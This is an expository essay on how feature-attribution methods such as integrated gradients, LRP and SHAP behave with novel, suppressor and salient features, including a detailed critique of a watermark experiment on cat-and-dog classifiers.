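Suppose a hospital introduces a new metal marker after training, and the weight for the marker's input, which was zero in every training image, is still at its random initial value of 0.3. On an X-ray with the marker, xᵢ = 1 and the disease logit rises by 0.3. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline both give the marker a score of 0.3. The score is faithful, because removing the marker lowers the logit by exactly that amount. But it doesn't reflect anything the classifier learned, since a different random start could have made the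 weight −0.3, and the marker would then have counted against the disease.

Weight decay changes this by shrinking every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, so after T steps the unused weight is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its starting value. With ηλ = 0.0001, about 37% remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. A developer can also keep the novel feature's score at 0 in a linear classifier by starting all weights at 0.

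A heatmap of absolute scores can make a novel feature that covers many pixels look many times as influential as it is, even though each pixel's score is correct. Suppose a sticker sets 400 pixels to 1 that were 0 in all training images, and the weights on those pixels started as independent random draws with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 400 contributions largely cancel, so the logit typically moves by about 0.2, but their absolute values add up to about 3.2.

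The same reasoning covers features that are constant but not 0. If a corner pixel has the value 1 in every training image, its weight receives exactly the same updates as the bias b, so training splits the classifier's constant offset towards one class between the weight and b. Subtracting each pixel's mean before training makes this pixel 0 in every training image, which is the empty-column case again.

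It also applies to new combinations of familiar features. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, their weights w₁ and w₂ receive equal updates, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. If the weights start at 0.4 and −0.2 and training raises their sum to 2, they end at 1.3 and 0.7. If the starting weights are swapped, they end at 0.7 and 1.3, and the network gives the same output on every training example. This is one reason to expect networks that differ only in their random starting values to produce different heatmaps. *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of 0.52 between the heatmaps of such networks for electrocardiograms.

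Only the few training examples that contain a rare feature update its weight. If a marker appears in a single training X-ray that the other features already classify correctly, s is near 0 and the weight hardly moves. If the X-ray is atypical and the classifier gets it wrong, s stays near 1 until the marker's weight has grown enough to help correct the error. Without weight decay, a marker that occurs in only one class gains weight for as long as training continues. Weight decay limits this growth. Once training has converged, the decay term λwᵢ must equal the average of y·s·xᵢ, which for a yes/no feature that occurs in a share p of the examples cannot exceed p in absolute value. The weight is therefore at most p/λ in absolute value. With λ = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for a marker in 1 X-ray in 1,000 and 50 for a marker in half of them. A linear classifier can thus be oversensitive or nearly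 insensitive to a rare feature, depending on how its developers trained it.

Only part of this carries over to deep networks. If the first layer connects every input to every unit, the weights leaving an always-zero input also keep their starting values. But the later layers have been trained, so the slope for that input is a random mixture of trained sensitivities, and its size is hard to predict. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position. A corner that was black in all training images therefore passes through weights trained on the rest of the image, which may respond strongly to the edges in a new watermark. The derivation does not determine how strongly, but *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports high scores for a watermark that was absent from the training data. The next section describes that experiment.

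### Features that cancel noise

A feature that carries no information about the label can also get a large score, even when the classifier has learned its weight well. Let z be +1 for patients with a disease and −1 for those without. A blood test measures x₁ = z + d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to the disease, and a second measurement records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The disease can't be predicted from x₂ alone, but the best model subtracts x₂, which is called a suppressor, to get f = x₁ − x₂ = z, which is always right.

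The table shows three patients with the disease. For the last column, we assume d follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Disturbance d | x₁, x₂ | Output | Gradient times input | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.62, 0.38 |
| 5 | 6, 5 | 1 | 6, −5 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| −5 | −4, −5 | 1 | −4, 5 | 0.12, 0.88 |

Integrated gradients from zero, basic LRP and marginal Shapley values all agree with gradient times input here, because the model is linear and both features average 0. The suppressor's score grows with the disturbance, even though the output never changes. In the last row, the informative feature even appears to count against the correct diagnosis. An unusually noisy measurement therefore produces large scores of opposite sign, and a heatmap of absolute values would show both features as important, although only one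 is informative. The plain gradient is 1 and −1 for every patient, so it also gives the suppressor a nonzero score, but that score does not change with extreme noise. The conditional Shapley values for these patients all lie between 0 and 1.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem for linear models in 2014. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) distinguish the features that influence the model (here x₁ and x₂) from those that depend statistically on the label (here only x₁). They argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if it belongs to the second set. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this requirement the statistical association property: a feature's score should be significantly non-zero only if the feature is associated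 with the label. When the 2021 group trained linear classifiers on synthetic images with known class-related pixels, most of the methods they tested, including LRP, SHAP and LIME, could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores by formula for a more general case. The two features now have noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ contains the signal. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

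w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the informative feature. Ranking features and keeping the top few would therefore not remove the suppressor. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP all give it non-zero scores. (The printed formula for integrated gradients contains squared feature values, which cannot be right for a linear model. The score is w₂(x₂ − x′₂), so it does vanish when x₂ equals its reference.)

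A few methods do give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. They all use statistics of the training data, which the gradient alone doesn't contain. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the blood-test example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, since the output is z and z is unrelated to d. In its original form, Pattern gives one score per feature for the whole model, so it can't explain the output for an individual patient. Haufe and colleagues cite more recent versions for individual inputs and non-linear models.

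One reply is that the model does use the suppressor, so a faithful score should show it. If someone changes x₂ from 5 to 0 and leaves x₁ at 6, the output rises from 1 to 6, and the score of −5 describes that effect exactly. Haufe and colleagues concede that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, but object that people want to know something else. Suppose the normal level of a blood marker differs between the sexes but the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts this difference, so sex gets a high score. A clinician may then conclude that sex affects the disease, and a regulator may suspect the model of discriminating by sex, although the model is using sex to correct for the difference in the marker.

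They also question what "use" means. If a patient's disturbance changed, x₁ and x₂ would change together and the output would stay the same. Editing only one entry of the record does change the output, but the edited record, with x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 0, would require a z of 6, which no patient has. However, giving suppressors zero scores would hide the −5 from a developer who needs to know what happens when the second instrument fails.

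The statistical association property also has trouble with interactions. Suppose the label is y = x₁ · x₂, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. A method with this property would have to treat both as unimportant. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that non-linear cases need further work.

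### The part of a logit that does not affect the decision

Even the claim that a score describes the classifier's output needs care, because a classifier has two kinds of output. It converts its logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + …)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, but does not change the probabilities, the decisions or the training loss. This is because the factor e^(g(x)) cancels in the softmax. For instance, if f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = −x₁, adding 100·x₂ to both changes the gradient of f₁ from (1, 0) to (1, 100), even though the probabilities still depend only on x₁.

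*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classification network. After a deliberate alteration of this kind, Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whatever it showed, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a large common term. For each example, the loss pushes the logits up or down by amounts that add up to zero across the classes. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore never changes the average of the classes' weights in the last layer. With 100 classes, this average starts out about a tenth as large as a typical weight, and weight decay shrinks it further. Optimisers that rescale each weight's updates separately can change the average. The VGG19 result therefore shows that someone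 could disguise a classifier in this way, but it is weaker evidence that an honestly trained classifier misleads its users.

Scores for the difference between two logits avoid the problem, since g cancels there too. Gradients of the loss also avoid it, but Srinivas and Fleuret note that these gradients are close to zero when the classifier is confident, so small random effects of training can dominate them.

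### Logits as a map of likely inputs

Srinivas and Fleuret interpret e^(fᵢ(x)), up to a constant, as a probability density that measures how likely the input x is among members of class i, assuming that all classes are equally common. The gradient of the logit is then the gradient of the log density. It points towards inputs that are more typical of the class according to the classifier, which differs from showing what separates the class from the others.

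This would matter a great deal for unusual features if the implied density matched the real data. If a feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every class, it carries no information about the label. The slope of its log density is −x, so each logit would have a gradient of −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −5 at x = 5. Gradient times input would give −0.25 and −25, so the extreme value's score would be a hundred times as large in magnitude as the ordinary value's. Both scores would accurately describe the logit, but the feature would have no effect on the class probabilities or the decision.

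But the densities implied by ordinary classifiers don't match the data that well. Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that its implied density was higher for images with added noise than for the real images. The bell-curve calculation therefore describes a tendency that could arise, but their measurements don't establish that it does in standard networks.

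They then tested whether heatmaps improve when the network's implied density matches the data more closely. They trained one version of the network with an extra term that improved the match (score matching), another with a term that worked against it, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. To check the densities, they started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise a class's logit, and used a separate classifier to label the results.

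| Network | Test accuracy | Generated images that the separate classifier recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Against the match | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

One test of the heatmaps replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average value and measured how well accuracy held up. Gradients from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks identified expendable pixels best. They beat the standard network's own gradients even when accuracy was measured on the standard network. This is hard to reconcile with treating a gradient heatmap as a record of what one particular network computes, and fits better with the idea that clear heatmaps reflect the structure of images. The density explanation is less secure, because the gradient penalty has no density objective and still did best at generating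 images, so the cause may be smoothness instead.

Srinivas generalises this worry in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*. Developers train a network on its outputs but interpret it through internal quantities such as gradients, which can differ greatly between networks with the same outputs. Two models can even agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. An example from the 2020 paper adds a small, high-frequency wave, ε·sin(m·x), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 100. The wave affects integrated gradients much less, since it can add at most 2ε to a feature's score, but no such limit applies when a function is added to all logits.

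Srinivas recommends training networks to be smooth so that their gradients can vary less. This helps people building a new classifier, but anyone trying to understand one already in use would have to replace it. In a comment under the essay, a reader connects the problem more directly to unusual inputs, explaining that models can agree nearly everywhere that matters yet differ in directions away from realistic data, which gradients and LIME also measure. The simplest example is the untrained weight of an empty column.

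### One function, two sets of LRP scores

A network's gradients with respect to its input depend only on the function it computes. Gradient times input and integrated gradients therefore give the same attributions for any two networks whose outputs are identical for all inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call this requirement implementation invariance. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance from unit to unit, so its scores can also depend on how the units are arranged.

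You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with y = x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where y = 24. The example uses the form of the epsilon rule that a variant called AttnLRP applies to products. For h = a · b with relevance R, each factor receives

(a · b) / (2·a·b ± ε) · R

which is half of R when ε is negligible. One network computes (x₁x₂)·x₃. It gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which splits into 6 and 6. The other computes x₁·(x₂x₃) and gives 12 to x₁.

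| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, network computes (x₁x₂)·x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP, network computes x₁·(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, either network | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drop in y when that input alone becomes 0, either network | 24 | 24 | 24 |

An extreme value does not receive a larger share under this rule. If x₃ were 400 instead of 4, it would still receive half of the total in the first network and a quarter in the second. For sums, by contrast, a larger contribution receives a larger share.

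The result matters for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because their attention layers multiply one computed quantity by another. You et al. trained small attention networks on handwritten digits with the two groupings, and the scores did not fully agree. In BERT, a transformer for text, an older variant of LRP that passes no relevance through the attention weights gave scores closer to the effect of removing single inputs than AttnLRP did.

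In a network of sums and ReLUs, the basic epsilon rule with the bias in the denominator equals gradient times input, so the attributions don't depend on how the units are arranged to compute the function. Leaving the bias out makes them depend on the arrangement. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 5) outputs 5 at (8, 2). If a single unit computes it, the rule divides the 5 between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 8 to 2, giving them 4 and 1. If one linear unit first computes x₁ − 5 = 3 and the next unit adds x₂, they receive 3 and 2.

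### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Implementation invariance does not guarantee that a reader can infer much from a score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who tries to infer from one feature's score how the output would change if that feature rose or fell by up to δ. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

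A model with one feature is enough to see the difficulty. Let the input be x = 1, the reference input 0 and δ = 0.2. Each of these models consists of two straight pieces that meet at x = 0.8:

| Model | Output at 0 | Slope between 0.8 and 1.2 | Output at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Under completeness, the score must equal f(1) − f(0). Models A and B have the same score, though raising the feature raises one output and lowers the other. Models A and C behave identically near the input but have opposite scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both.

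Two assumptions stand behind the proof. The feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the input, with some of the reference inputs outside the interval of interest. And the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. The theorem then says that for any rule that infers local behaviour from the score,

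specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the question is whether the output rises or falls, these are the rates of correct answers the rule guarantees for the two kinds of model. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee a better combination. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem is about what readers can't learn from it as a result. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as making a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

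A guarantee for every conceivable model is a lot to ask, and training might never produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two answers. The first is an average over the simple models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard bell curve. For a reference distribution with a mean of 0 and an average of xⁿ between ½ and 1, the score has the wrong sign for the slope in more than a quarter of cases. (The main text omits the condition on the mean, but the result fails without it.)

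The second is an experiment on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. Moving single features by up to 10% of their range showed how the output actually responded. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted this response little better than random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat chance by much on the images. The image test is severe because it evaluates individual pixels, whereas people who look at heatmaps usually judge whole regions.

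Correlated features cause a separate impossibility. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint whose main proof takes four lines, concludes that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under such correlation. "Complete" here means that the ranking covers every pair of features, not that scores add up. For example, suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ are equally accurate, but a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one and x₂ first for the other. If retraining turns one model into the other, the ranking must either change or leave the pair unranked. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that separate scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. It dismisses the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as an unsurprising fact about highly non-linear models, which is unfair because the theorem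 needs only models with a single bend.

Attribution can still be useful. For a linear model, the usual methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a small enough change, the plain gradient reliably separates features that the output is sensitive to from those it is not. The theorem does not apply to a feature that is either present or absent, because such a feature has no range of nearby values.

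For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input many times and recording the output. If the output can change by at most L times the change in the feature, then n random alterations detect an effect of size ε within a range δ with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm when the model ignores the feature. With L = 1, an effect of 1% and a range of 5%, five alterations of a single feature detect the effect more than 90% of the time. For ten watermark pixels that can vary independently, the number rises to roughly 20,000, and the same arithmetic gives about 200 million for twenty. An evaluator who brightens or dims the whole watermark as one feature needs only five again.

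## An experiment with learned, irrelevant and never-seen watermarks

Researchers confirmed one of the best-known findings made with LRP by removing a whole watermark and adding it to other photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns from across the image and passes the summary to a linear model. It recognised horses almost as well as a neural network did, with an average precision of 80.5% against 81.6%. But its LRP heatmaps for horses tended to be brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a copyright watermark.

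They then removed the watermark from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer classified it as a horse. It did label a picture of a sports car on a meadow as a horse after they added the watermark. Researchers call this reliance on an accidental cue a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.

The edits show that the classifier used the watermark, but not that the heatmap highlighted it for that reason. Clark and colleagues suspect that a heatmap might highlight a bright logo just because it stands out, even if the classifier had learned nothing from it. Testing this requires classifiers trained on images where the same watermark was irrelevant to the label, and others trained on images without it.

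### Three kinds of network

Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and trained networks to tell the two apart under three conditions.

| Training condition | Dogs with the watermark | Cats with the watermark | Role of the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 80% | 20% | Evidence for "dog" |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | None, though it may act as a suppressor |
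| Never exposed | 0% | 0% | A novel feature when it appears in a test image |

The watermark is a translucent logo with a line of text, near the top of the image. It covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels (12%) and lightens each one from x to 1 − m(1 − x), where m lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Where the watermark is most opaque (m = 0.2), a dark pixel with a value of 0.3 becomes 0.86.

They divided the photographs into training, validation and test images in five different ways and trained five networks from different random starts on each division, which gave 25 networks per condition. All were small networks with three convolutional layers. They then ran each network on its 1,440 test photographs twice, once without the watermark and once with it. The two versions of each photograph differ only in the watermark's pixels, so any change in the heatmap comes from the watermark.

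The study computed heatmaps with deconvolution, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and the epsilon and alpha-beta rules of LRP. For comparison, it used two heatmaps that do not depend on any network. One is the image itself, with each pixel's value as its score. The other is the output of a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and so responds to edges.

To measure how strongly a heatmap highlights the watermark, they used the ratio

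relative importance = average absolute score of the watermark's pixels / average absolute score of all pixels

For a clean image, the calculation uses the pixels that the watermark would have covered. A value of 1 means that these pixels have an average score. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a value of 2 means that it receives 24% of the total absolute score. The ratio would reach its maximum of 8.3 if every other pixel scored 0.

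### Whether the networks used the watermark

Comparing heatmaps is only useful if the networks learned different things about the watermark. The study checked this with the AUROC, the probability, expressed as a percentage, that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. A perfect network scores 100, and guessing scores 50.

| Network's training condition | Watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Watermark on half of each | No watermark |
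|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Never exposed | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Networks trained with the informative watermark relied on it, since their AUROC dropped by 13 points when the watermark no longer indicated a dog. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark did about equally well on all three test sets.

We can also calculate how much the watermark should change the output. Within each class, watermarks were assigned to photographs at random. An ideal classifier in the informative condition would therefore multiply the odds of "dog" by 0.8/0.2 = 4 when the watermark is present and divide them by 4 when it is absent. Adding the watermark would raise the difference between the dog and cat logits by 2·ln 4, or about 2.8. In the uninformative condition, the ideal change is 0. The real networks will not have matched these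 numbers exactly, but a method that accurately measures the watermark's net effect should show a clear difference between the two conditions.

### Four predictions and the scores

Clark and colleagues compared four possible reasons for a high score:

- **Informativeness:** the watermark should score much higher in networks for which it was informative than in the others.
- **Suppression:** it should score higher in networks trained with the uninformative watermark than in never-exposed ones, because a network can improve by subtracting the watermark from the animal beneath it.
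- **Outlier:** it should score high only in never-exposed networks, to which it is new.
- **Salience:** it should score about equally high in all networks, because it is bright and has sharp edges.

The table gives the relative importance without and with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Method | Informative | Uninformative | Never exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.05 → 1.37 | 1.05 → 1.29 | 1.24 → 1.77 |
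| Integrated gradients | 1.11 → 1.85 | 1.04 → 1.68 | 1.19 → 2.38 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.11 → 1.83 | 1.04 → 1.67 | 1.18 → 2.32 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.16 → 1.91 | 1.07 → 1.71 | 1.20 → 2.25 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 1.01 → 2.03 | 0.98 → 1.70 | 1.14 → 3.03 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.06 → 1.69 | same | same |
| Raw image (no network) | 0.98 → 1.40 | same | same |

For every method and condition, the relative importance is close to 1 without the watermark and rises when the watermark is added, usually to about 2. The presence of the watermark explains between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (the epsilon rule) of the variation in this measure. Whether the training condition was informative or uninformative explains only 2 to 3%. The Laplace filter, which uses no network, gives the watermark almost exactly the same relative importance as integrated gradients does in the uninformative condition.

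A developer who saw a relative importance of 1.8 on one watermarked photograph could not tell whether the network had learned to use the watermark. Placing the watermark at random positions instead of a fixed one gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main cause of high scores and that what the networks learned is a minor one.

The suppression hypothesis fits the results worst. It predicts higher scores in the uninformative condition than in the never-exposed one, but all five methods gave the opposite result.

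One of their arguments against informativeness is weak for integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. When the watermark's position is fixed, its absence indicates "cat" as strongly as its presence indicates "dog", so they expected informative networks to give the area a high score even in clean photographs. But in this study both methods measured scores relative to a black image, which has no watermark either, so they cannot be expected to give a missing watermark a score.

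### The networks that had never seen it

The salience hypothesis also predicts small differences between training conditions, but the never-exposed networks don't fit this prediction. With integrated gradients, adding the watermark raises its relative importance by 1.19 in never-exposed networks, compared with 0.74 in the informative condition and 0.65 in the uninformative one. Across the five methods, the rise is 1.4 to 2.6 times as large in never-exposed networks as in networks exposed to the watermark during training.

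Image salience cannot explain the difference, because all the networks received the same type of image and the same watermark. The pixel values that enter the formulas don't depend on the training condition either, so the difference has to come from the networks' sensitivity to the watermark.

Clark and colleagues report that the training condition explains 3 to 26% of the variation when they compare never-exposed networks with informative ones, and 10 to 33% when they compare them with uninformative ones. These percentages understate the effect of novelty because they are calculated from clean and watermarked photographs together. Clean photographs can't show a network's reaction to the watermark. The large gap between clean and watermarked photographs also adds to the total variation, so any other effect accounts for a smaller share of it.

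The published means and standard errors are enough to estimate the shares for watermarked photographs alone. Each standard error covers 720 photographs, so multiplying it by √720 gives the spread between individual photographs. For integrated gradients the results are:

| Conditions compared | Variation explained, all photographs (published) | Watermarked photographs only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
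| Informative and uninformative | 2% | 11% |
| Never exposed and informative | 7% | 45% |
| Never exposed and uninformative | 13% | 59% |

The same calculation reproduces the published column when applied to all photographs. For the other four methods, the estimates for watermarked photographs are roughly 9 to 19% in the first comparison, 26 to 64% in the second and 47 to 67% in the third. A visible watermark's score therefore depends a good deal on whether it appeared in the training data, and much less on whether it was informative.

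The paper reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁶ for all these differences, but they may make the results seem more certain than they are. The statistical analysis used one division of the data and averaged the scores of five networks per condition, so the p-values reflect how consistent the differences are across photographs. They provide little information about how much the results would change with another five networks.

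Clark and colleagues first write in their discussion that the results rule out informativeness, suppression and novelty as explanations, but later concede that they cannot completely dismiss informativeness or novelty. The later statement fits their data better.

### How much of the extra score is faithful

The higher scores in never-exposed networks would be an error of the methods only if the watermark had no matching effect on the output. It seems to have had some effect, because the AUROC of these networks fell from 89.8 on clean photographs to 87.1 when half of each class had the watermark, and to 84.7 when it was mostly on dogs.

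The networks scored 84.7 on the test set where most of the watermarks were on dogs and 87.1 on the other, even though both sets have the watermark on half of their photographs. If the watermark merely obscured part of the picture, the two scores should have been about the same. On average, it must therefore have shifted the networks' output towards "cat", although no training image could have taught them this. The networks also differed more from one another on the first of these sets, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points compared with 1.0 on clean photographs. This would be expected if the response to a novel feature is a by-product of filters that training shaped for other purposes, as with the untrained weights.

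By contrast, the AUROC of networks trained with the uninformative watermark hardly changed, and the watermark's scores were lowest in these networks. Exposure may therefore lower the score, rather than novelty raising it. Training on equal numbers of watermarked cats and dogs pushes a network to ignore the watermark, and a network that was never exposed to it had no such training.

However, the scores don't track the networks' reliance on the watermark very well. Moving the watermark from half of each class to mostly dogs changes the AUROC by 13 points in informative networks and by about 2 in never-exposed ones, so the watermark has a much larger systematic effect on the choice between dog and cat in the informative networks. Yet all five methods give the watermark a higher score in the never-exposed networks. This supports the claim that the scores are a poor guide to what a network has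 learned, though a watermark could also shift individual outputs up and down in ways that an AUROC doesn't capture.

The study could have settled the matter by reporting how much adding the watermark to each photograph changed the logit. The integrated gradients scores would sum to this change if the clean photograph were the reference input.

The relative importance uses absolute scores, which can be large even when the pixels' contributions cancel out, as they largely did for the 400-pixel sticker. A network that has learned to neutralise an uninformative watermark might well produce this pattern. Clark and colleagues chose absolute values to measure importance regardless of class. But a heatmap with signs, such as the one that exposed the horse classifier, gives users information that this measure leaves out.

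The study did not measure the scores of the cats and dogs themselves, so a relative importance of 2 does not mean that the watermark scores higher than the animal. Its authors acknowledge that the animals may score as high or higher in some photographs.

### Turning the colours around

In the main experiment, the watermark has both high pixel values and sharp edges. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with new networks trained on inverted data, in which 0 is the brightest colour and 1 the darkest. This gives the watermark low pixel values without changing how the photographs look or how strong the edges are. Every AUROC was within one point of its original value.

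| Method | Effect of the watermark on its relative importance, inverted encoding |
|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | Lower |
| LRP, epsilon rule | Lower |
| Integrated gradients | Lower in the informative and uninformative conditions, no visible change in never-exposed networks |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | Higher, as before |
| Deconvolution | Higher, as before |

The reversal follows from the formulas. Inverting the encoding changes a watermark pixel from 0.86 to 0.14, and in a network that computes the same function of the picture, the slope keeps its size but changes sign. If the slope is g, gradient times input changes from 0.86·g to −0.14·g, so the absolute score falls to about a sixth. In the original encoding, the watermark instead raises the relative importance of the raw pixel values by 43%, so even a network with unchanged slopes would give the area a higher score.

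The informative networks relied on the watermark as much as before, and their AUROC fell from 92 to 78 when it stopped being informative. Yet three of the five methods now gave the watermarked area a lower score than the same area without a watermark. This may be the study's most worrying result for anyone looking for faulty classifiers, because a developer using those heatmaps could easily miss the fault.

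Inverting the colours changes the meaning of zero from black to white, so the scores now measure distance from white, and the pale watermark is close to white. The reversal therefore does not prove that these methods ignore the network. If the network computes the same function of the picture, changing the reference input from 0 to 1 would restore the original integrated gradients scores, but the epsilon rule has no reference input that the user can change.

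"Salience" is also a doubtful name for the cause. The photographs look identical in both encodings, so the watermark stands out equally well in each. The three methods that reversed must therefore be responding to how far a pixel's numerical value is from zero. Clark and colleagues agree that raw intensity matters more than edges for most methods, but they count both as salience.

Integrated gradients is an exception in networks never exposed to the watermark. The low pixel values should push the score down, while the greater sensitivity to an unfamiliar watermark should push it up. The lack of visible change is consistent with the two effects roughly cancelling.

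The alpha-beta rule may have kept its upward shift because it divides each unit's relevance in fixed proportions that add up to 1. A group of dim pixels can therefore receive as much total relevance as a group of bright ones. With gradient times input, which the epsilon rule resembles, the total shrinks along with the pixel values.

### Lighter and darker photographs

A second study altered the lightness of whole photographs instead of adding a logo. It used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with each pixel described by its hue, lightness and saturation. The average lightness was about 1/2 in the standard version of each photograph, 1/3 in a darkened version and 2/3 in a brightened version.

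In the informative condition, half of the animal pictures were dark and half of the vehicle pictures were bright. In the uninformative condition, a quarter of each class was dark and a quarter was bright. The remaining networks were trained only on standard photographs. The measure was the lightness channel's total absolute score divided by the average of the three channels' totals.

Networks trained with informative lightness depended on it heavily. Their AUROC fell from 96.8 on data of the same kind to 64.3 when lightness no longer indicated the class. But with every method except deconvolution, the lightness scores mainly followed the brightness of the test photograph. Bright photographs scored higher than dark ones in all three conditions. The gap was somewhat wider in the informative condition, especially with the alpha-beta rule.

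This is the study's best evidence against novelty as a general cause of high scores. Both the dark and the bright photographs were unusual for networks trained on standard ones, so novelty alone should have raised the score for both, but it fell for the dark photographs. The test was mild, however, because every lightness value had occurred in training and only the mix of values was new. These networks' AUROC fell by only about 2 points on the altered photographs.

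Deconvolution, whose formula does not contain the pixel's value, behaved differently. In the uninformative and never-exposed conditions, brightening or darkening a photograph did not noticeably change its lightness scores. In the informative condition, the scores rose slightly for both dark and bright photographs, which is desirable because both extremes were clues to the class. In the watermark study, however, deconvolution was no better than the other methods at distinguishing an informative watermark from an uninformative one.

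### How far the result extends

Three of the five methods share a factor, the pixel's distance from black, so the five provide less independent evidence than five unrelated methods would. With a single black image as its reference, GradientSHAP estimates integrated gradients from black by random sampling, so the two have nearly identical scores throughout. The epsilon rule also compares with zero. The experiment did not test reference inputs drawn from the training data or the plain gradient, which lacks the distance factor.

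The LRP settings are also open to question. Clark and colleagues used default settings and one rule for the whole network, partly to make their results comparable with the horse study. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found a problem with zero-valued inputs when they analysed networks that play Atari games. Black pixels, encoded as 0, would have received no relevance, so the team switched to a different rule in the lowest layer, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. Tuning such choices may help, but Clark and colleagues reply that a user with an unfamiliar model rarely knows the right answer to tune them against.

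They also write, mistakenly, that their LRP parameters are identical to those that led to the watermark finding in the horse study. The heatmap that exposed the watermark was for the Fisher vector classifier, and it combined the epsilon rule with one that spreads relevance evenly over small image patches. The alpha-beta setting they copied was used for the same study's neural network, whose heatmap did not highlight the watermark.

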